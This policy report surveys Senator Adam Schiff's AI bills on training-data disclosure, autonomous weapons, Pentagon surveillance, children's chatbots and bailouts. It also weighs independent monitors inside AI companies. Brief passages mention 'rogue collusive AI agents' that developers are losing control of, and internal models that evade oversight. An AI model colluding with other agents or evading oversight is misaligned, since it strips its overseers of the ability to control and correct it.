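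The CLEAR Act meets that objection by covering only registered works. Owners already have to register before suing for infringement, which makes this limit less of a loss to them. Snell & Wilmer expected the bill to encourage more owners to register. People who never register, including most amateurs, would learn nothing from the database.

The new text doesn't solve the harder problem of incomplete records. A developer would have to work out which items in its dataset had been registered. Critics made this argument against AB 412, a California bill with a similar duty. In *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works that developers could check, and that software companies can register code without revealing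 it. A story or photograph on a forum may carry no sign of who owns it.

The CLEAR Act is stricter in one way than the version of AB 412 that Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) criticized. That version required developers to document the works they knew they had used and to make "reasonable efforts" to identify others, a phrase Brookings thought too vague. The CLEAR Act doesn't mention reasonable efforts, so a developer that searched carefully but missed one registered photograph would still have filed an incomplete notice. A judge could decline to impose a penalty, but the bill gives no guidance on when to do so.

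The difficulty depends on the material. A published book usually carries a title and an author's name that a developer can look up, but music is harder to identify. Chauvet recalled that the industry had such trouble identifying songs and their owners that a 2018 law created a body to run a streaming license.

The first bill also required a new notice whenever somebody significantly altered a dataset. The CLEAR Act ties the notice to a model's first use or release, which gives developers a fixed point for drawing up the list. But it doesn't define when an updated model becomes a new one, which a company that retrains its chatbot every few weeks would need to know. The 30-day wait would also apply to commercial use in-house, such as a developer using a new model to write its own software.

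Chauvet doubted that the Copyright Office could run the database, because in 2024 the office was still modernizing its existing systems. The CLEAR Act would give the office the money from penalties to offset its operating costs. That funding would be unreliable, because if every developer complied, the office would receive the most notices and the least money.

EFF and Brookings both argued that AB 412 would favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. The CLEAR Act would make this problem worse than the 2024 bill would have. The 2024 bill applied only to products designed for consumers, while the CLEAR Act covers noncommercial releases and has no exemption for small developers or academic researchers. A $2.5 million penalty would be trivial for the largest AI companies but could put a startup out of business.

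Brookings objected more broadly that lawmakers should wait for the courts. If training is fair use, it argued, disclosure is unnecessary, and if training is infringement, copyright owners can already sue. The second point is weak, because people can't sue over copying they don't know about. Brookings conceded that owners would still need a way to find out, and said the problem would be "best addressed at the federal level," where Schiff is trying to address it.

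### Are there better ways to tell creators?

The European Union requires less detail than Schiff's bills would but allows larger fines. Since August 2025, companies offering general-purpose models there have had to publish a summary of their training data on a standard template. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Shen and colleagues put the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent would be $300 million, or 120 times the CLEAR Act's yearly cap.

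California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since 2022, while Schiff's bills set no such cutoff. Shen and colleagues examined the first responses and found that OpenAI described its sources in general terms, Google said that its datasets may include copyrighted material, and Anthropic gave the most detail. A novelist could not tell from any of these responses whether a developer had used a particular book. The CLEAR Act would have the same problem if the Register accepted summaries this vague.

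Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block even AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech and forces the company to give up trade secrets. A public list of individual works would reveal far more about how a company trains its models, and neither of Schiff's bills has a clause protecting confidential information.

Shen and colleagues argued that creators need to be able to get a yes-or-no answer about a specific work. By June 2026, amendments had turned AB 412 into roughly that kind of bill. An owner would send a developer the work's registration number, and the developer would have 30 days to search its data and reply. After that, each day's delay could cost $1,000. This approach largely solves the problem of missing records, because owners identify their own works, and it keeps the rest of the dataset private. But owners must ask each developer separately and trust the search. AB 412 stalled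 in the California Senate's Appropriations Committee on 13 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*.

Schiff also cosponsors the TRAIN Act, a federal bill that would require disclosure on request. It would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena, a legal demand for records, to find out whether a developer trained on their works, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress*. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, reintroduced it in the Senate in July 2025 with Schiff and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House version in January 2026.

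The TRAIN Act would fix the CLEAR Act's worst weakness by letting copyright owners subpoena training records if they suspected that a notice was incomplete. If the records showed that their work had been used, they could sue under the CLEAR Act. On its own, the TRAIN Act would also be easier to comply with than the CLEAR Act, since developers would search for particular works instead of trying to identify every registered work in their data.

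Neither bill has become law. The Senate referred Schiff's bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *CLEAR Act* lists no later step. Like the AI Ads Act, both bills must pass by January 2027. Giella reported that the White House believes training on copyrighted works is lawful and has asked Congress not to influence the courts' decision on fair use. A disclosure law could be consistent with that request, because it would leave the decision to judges while giving copyright owners better evidence.

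## What does he want from AI regulation more broadly?

Schiff wants binding federal rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and independent monitors working inside those companies. He made the case on 13 September 2026 in an essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He asks whether Congress is "asleep at the wheel" as the country heads toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

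The essay covers much more than the forged recordings that first drew him to the subject. Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, and that researchers and developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents." Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and collusive ones would work together. He mentioned a week of news and warnings but named no incident, model or company, so readers can't check how well the events support his alarm.

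Schiff calls himself far from an expert, so he bases his case for action more on Congress's record than on technical evidence. He argued that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, did too little about foreign interference online, and must not fail again. He saw the first failure up close in 2019, when all he could do about deepfakes on Facebook, Google and Twitter was write to the companies.

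### Monitors inside the companies

The essay's most specific idea is to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency. Schiff presented it as a promising suggestion from others. He wants a law that requires monitors at every company, "not simply those who agree to do so," and that makes companies pace new developments safely. He wrote that voluntary commitments, in which companies promise to follow safety practices that no law requires, "will not cut it."

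The companies have since volunteered for some of this. On 29 September, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

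Anthropic and OpenAI went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR and three other organizations, which publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

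These arrangements are close to what Schiff described, but each company negotiated its own terms and no law prevents it from changing them. A statute could guarantee access, even to developers that don't want monitors. But the essay doesn't explain who would appoint and pay the monitors, or whether they could delay a dangerous release or only report on it. Monitors who can only report would give the public more information, but they wouldn't control the pace of development.

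Schiff also said regulation should not lock in monopolies, bypass important state laws or cede ground to China. Putting monitors at every company could work against the aim of avoiding monopolies, because the cost would burden a startup much more than OpenAI. Slowing development conflicts with the aim of not ceding ground to China, unless Chinese companies slow down too. He offered no way to resolve either conflict. He also wanted any debate on regulation to address jobs, taxes and energy costs, and said he was working on major legislation in that area.

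### Should Washington replace state AI laws?

The dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, began in earnest in May 2025, when House Republicans backed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws as part of a tax bill. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, called the ban a giant gift to Big Tech in *Schrier Opening at Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Schrier, 2025). Schiff voted with the majority that July when the Senate removed it from the bill, 99 to 1.

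President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. In his office's statement of 12 December 2025, *Sen. Schiff Statement on Trump AI Executive Order Preempting State Safeguards*, Schiff accused the president of trying to preempt meaningful safeguards and "replace them with nothing." He noted that Republican governors had objected too. But he also said that Congress and the federal government "should certainly take the lead," and that states had to act because Washington hadn't. He was objecting to preemption without federal rules, which leaves open the possibility that he would accept it with them.

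The Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, offers such a trade. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have to cover risks from models that companies use only internally, including models that evade oversight. Breaking the safety rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

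There is a good case for a single national rule on development. A company can change how its chatbot treats users in one state, but it can't sensibly train a separate model for each state. The strictest large state may therefore decide how companies build models for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in its laws. A catastrophe would also affect people in other states. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could better implement the transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules that California, New York and Illinois have adopted, and that state attorneys general would still enforce them.

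Opponents think the draft gives up too much by preempting state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, and that states had often acted on technology while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify preemption.

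The draft answers the objection Schiff made in December 2025, because it would replace state laws with enforceable duties. He doesn't mention the draft in his September essay. Whether it would pass his newer test depends on which state laws he considers important, and it would fail if they include California's frontier safety law. It would also displace AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, before Congress has passed the CLEAR Act or a similar law.

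### The Anthropic dispute and the HALO Act

Schiff's most detailed AI bill regulates the government itself. It followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to develop weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access. The Trump administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to an Axios story that Schiff's office reprinted as *Sen. Schiff "drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying"* (2026). Republican Senator Thom Tillis called the administration's conduct "sophomoric." The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead. MeriTalk reported that two court cases between Anthropic and the Pentagon were still under way in June.

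In March, Schiff was drafting a bill and considering using the annual defense act to pass it. He introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act on 8 June as S. 4697, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. LegiScan's *Comments* (2026) listed him as the only sponsor that month.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) covers weapons that use AI to propose, rank or attack targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select or engage targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has already selected, either a single target or a specific group, such as a particular tank formation. The bill bans neither kind, so it is more permissive than Anthropic was.

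Instead, it would make a "designated commander" legally accountable for every engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. This person would be the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon and would have final control over the use of force. The rule would make it harder for senior officers to blame software or a junior operator. But the commander could be a general far from the fighting, and because one officer can answer for a whole class of engagements, the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone examines each target.

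The weapon would have to stay within a set time, area and list of targets, and break off if it couldn't. The commander would have to review any major expansion of those limits. If an unmanned weapon lost contact with its operators, it could not choose new targets. Operators would need clear procedures for shutting it down, and the military would keep records of the data, logic and human actions behind the weapon's choice of targets.

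Three senior Pentagon officials would have to approve each weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three would review it again before the military fielded it. A material change in its algorithms, mission or targets would require a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons that can't operate autonomously wouldn't need these reviews, and neither would human-supervised defenses against sudden attacks on bases and ships, unless those defenses covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

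The military would have to test weapons in realistic conditions with civilians present, check their cybersecurity every quarter and keep a central record of failures. Testers "may" also examine whether operators have enough time to think and reject a recommendation, but this should be mandatory given how fast the military now works. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran. In early tests, the Pentagon's Maven targeting software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

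The bill also restricts the Pentagon's use of AI away from the battlefield. It would prohibit:

- profiling or monitoring people solely because they exercise their legal rights
- tracking the location of anyone in the United States without a court order or other legal authority
- buying personal data that another party collected in a way the bill forbids to the Pentagon
- inferring anyone's emotions, religion, ethnicity, immigration status or political identity
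- removing humans from decisions critical to the president's, including decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The same limits would apply to the data and systems if the Pentagon shared them with another federal agency. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says he drew these bans from an existing national security memorandum on AI.

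Some of the bans are probably too broad. The ban on inferring religion or political identity protects everyone, not only Americans, so it could stop analysts from using AI for ordinary work on foreign armed groups. The bill's exceptions, however, could defeat its purpose, because they exempt unarmed platforms, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons, from the surveillance bans as well as the weapons rules. Read literally, they would let an unarmed drone or a data-analysis program do much of what the bill forbids. Schiff almost certainly didn't intend this, since he said the bill would protect Americans from unlawful domestic surveillance. Congress could easily fix it by limiting those exceptions to the weapons rules.

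Other parts of the bill need work too. Personnel could report misuse of AI confidentially, except in cases of "significant misconduct," but it's unclear whether that means misconduct by the person reporting or by the people they report. The Pentagon would have about a year after enactment to review the weapons it already uses. It would then have to "immediately cease all use" of any it couldn't certify, yet the same clause calls for it to justify continuing to use them while it fixes them. The bill sets no penalty for violations, so pressure to comply would have to come from Congress, which would receive regular reports, including accounts of civilian casualties.

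### Did any of it enter the defense bill?

Just Security compared HALO with other senators' bills and judged its testing rules the most comprehensive. It also singled out Schiff's requirement that operators check a system's output against the law of armed conflict. Its main criticisms were that none of the bills fully defined meaningful human control or systematically required an assessment of the harm AI might do to civilians, and that they all focused on the final decision to strike, even though AI may have shaped the list of targets long before a commander sees it.

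The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense bill on 10 June, two days after Schiff introduced HALO. The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and include substantial parts of one by Mark Kelly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Coons's office, linked the Coons-Reed bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies, so the Anthropic dispute helped motivate that bill too.

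| Subject | HALO Act | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Human judgment | The same basic duty for all covered weapons | Two levels, depending on the risk to life |
| Testing | Realistic conditions, with civilians present | Realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries |
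| Failures | Central record | Central record, including near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in decisions to start or stop using them | AI may not decide to launch or detonate them |
| Domestic surveillance | Detailed bans, including on some data purchases | Bans on certain activities, in less specific terms |

Just Security thought the committee's text drew on "most or all" of the major Senate proposals. Those proposals overlap so much that similarities to Schiff's bill don't prove the committee used his wording. The closest match to his main idea is section 1653, which calls for regulations to keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. But O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly had won a provision on human authority over lethal force. The committee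 left out most of Schiff's detailed surveillance rules, the most distinctive part of his bill.

In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defense bill that the House had passed with one that only the Senate committee had approved. The House version contains weaker AI safeguards. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust ones. Negotiators for the two chambers can drop provisions from either version.

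Three House members offered a simpler rule in July. Their bill would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an AI weapon and, for five years, make commanders confirm AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That check would slow the military down, but it addresses bad target lists more directly than HALO does. The bill also has a Republican sponsor, Tom Barrett of Michigan, which HALO lacked when Schiff introduced it.

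### Children, schools and farms

Schiff and Republican Senator John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a bill on chatbots, on 23 June 2026, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Schiff's office. Schiff had already urged the Federal Trade Commission to act on chatbots after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in 2025 following months of conversations with one.

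The bill would require companies to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children. It would ban chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or make them unhealthily dependent. If a child seemed at risk of imminent harm, the company would have to offer outside crisis help and promptly notify the parents. The company could not advertise to children, or sell their data without a parent's consent. The bill would also ban chatbots from generating sexual deepfakes, a harm that Schiff's 2018 letter on deepfakes mostly did not address.

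The bill would require companies to pay for annual independent safety audits and publish summaries. Of the provisions in his bills, this comes closest to the monitors he called for in September. The bill's duty to estimate which users are children may lead companies to collect more data about everyone, since they would have to examine adults too. Its duty to alert parents might leave a child worse off if the child had confided in a chatbot because of abuse at home.

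Two smaller bills would promote AI. The LIFT AI Act, which Schiff and South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds introduced in April, would support National Science Foundation grants to teach schoolchildren about AI and train their teachers. The American Federation of Teachers, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed it, according to *Sens. Schiff, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2026), from Schiff's office. The technology companies had little reason to object, since the bill imposes no duties on them and would teach future customers about AI.

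The FARM AI Act is mainly the work of Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, and Schiff joined as one of several cosponsors in May. It would direct agricultural research money toward AI and have the Department of Agriculture's extension service teach farmers to use it, according to *Schiff Joins Bipartisan Senators in Introducing FARM AI Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). All three bills have the same January 2027 deadline as his others.

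### No bailouts

In November, Schiff (2026) announced a Wall Street Journal op-ed with the message that no AI company is too big to fail and that taxpayers should not rescue one. Four days later, Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that he would be the first senator to introduce a resolution against AI bailouts, and would do so when Congress returned. In *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail* (Schiff, 2026), a video he posted on 1 December, he put the past year's investment in AI at $1 trillion and warned of a financial crisis if technology companies couldn't pay back their investors.

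House Democrats Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California had already introduced a similar resolution with 11 colleagues on 29 October, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (2026) attributes as much as 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022 to AI-related stocks. It also compares one AI company, worth about 16 percent of US economic output, with the leading technology company of the 1990s, which peaked below 6 percent. The resolution calls on Congress to refuse money and special regulatory treatment to failing companies and banks, and instead to help workers, retirees and others who are harmed.

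The reasoning is that investors take bigger risks when they expect a rescue, so Congress should rule one out early. But such a resolution only states an opinion, and nobody could enforce it, which is the same weakness Schiff sees in the AI companies' voluntary commitments. Much of the AI industry's debt comes from private lenders whose exposure the public can't see. If their losses threatened pensions or ordinary banks, Congress would come under heavy pressure to step in, as it did in 2008.
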